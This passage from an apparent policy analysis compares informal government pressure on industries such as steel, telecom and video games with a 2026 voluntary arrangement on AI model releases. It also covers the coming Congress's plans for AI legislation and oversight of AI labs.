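|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel prices, 1962 | Untested | Passed | Untested | Passed | U.S. Steel gave in within days, partly because some competitors had not raised their prices and could take its orders. |
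| Team Telecom's informal reviews, to 2020 | Passed | Passed | Untested | Passed | Foreign-owned carriers needed a license, whoever was president. |
| COVID-19 posts, 2021 | Failed | Mixed | Mixed | Failed | Platforms refused many requests, Twitter dropped its COVID-19 rules after Musk bought it in 2022, and the next administration settled the main lawsuit. |
| Review of cryptography papers, from 1981 | Passed | Passed | Untested | Failed | Authors could refuse without ending the scheme, but the field outgrew the few researchers it relied on. |
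| British press notices, from 1912 | Passed | Passed | Untested | Mixed | Editors kept cooperating after disputes, but large technology companies stayed out. |
| AI releases, 2026 | Mixed | Failed | Untested | Doubtful | Sacks only delayed the June order, but Anthropic's refusal led to a formal one, and the framework leaves out Chinese and open-weight developers. |

Informal arrangements last partly because they are rarely challenged in court, but the lack of challenges is not evidence that they are lawful. Companies that never agreed to an arrangement are a bigger threat to it. Team Telecom avoided this problem because new companies needed the government's permission to enter the market, whereas American customers can download a Chinese AI model without anyone's permission.

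Competitors made the pressure more effective in the steel dispute, because buyers could turn to a company that had done what Kennedy wanted. But AI customers who dislike a delay can turn to a company that has not agreed to one.

### Does pressure delay legislation or lead to it?

With video games, informal pressure replaced federal legislation and proved more durable than a state statute. In 1994 senators introduced a bill to create a federal commission on game ratings unless the industry produced its own system. The companies set up a ratings board that year, the bill died, and the voluntary ratings are still in use. California's 2005 law against selling violent games to minors never took effect, because the courts blocked it and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2011.

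Congress legislated on Chinese telecom equipment and phone surveillance after a period of informal cooperation. The game ratings cost companies little and covered most of the industry. In telecom, however, small carriers kept buying Huawei equipment, and phone companies that had helped the NSA needed protection from lawsuits. AI looks more like telecom because important developers are outside the framework and labs that cooperate with officials may face legal claims from customers. Both problems give Congress reasons to act.

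So far, however, the administration has used voluntary measures while resisting binding ones. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord that six companies signed in September 2026 was a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposed. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the legislative proposals in an earlier House report obsolete.

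The labs disagree about how to reach a federal law. Gao reports that OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wants California, New York and Illinois to adopt similar laws, which Congress could then turn into a single national standard. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. Members of Congress who would prefer to wait can cite that disagreement as a reason.

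Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Congresswoman Lori Trahan plans a bill requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models, and another clarifying when companies are liable for harm their systems cause, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story. Trump could veto either bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so many Republicans would have to support it. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a routine bill that has to pass each year, which Trump would find harder to veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

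The new Congress could weaken informal pressure without passing a law. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. If committees asked about requests from the White House, a lab that agreed to one could no longer count on keeping that private. It might then insist on getting the next request in writing.

Congress may also add pressure. In October, Democratic committee leaders, who were still in the minority, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX asking them to describe their security practices and report cases where their AI tools had acted in unintended ways. The companies were free to decline, but from January some of the same Democrats will probably lead committees that can issue subpoenas, so the companies will have more reason to answer.
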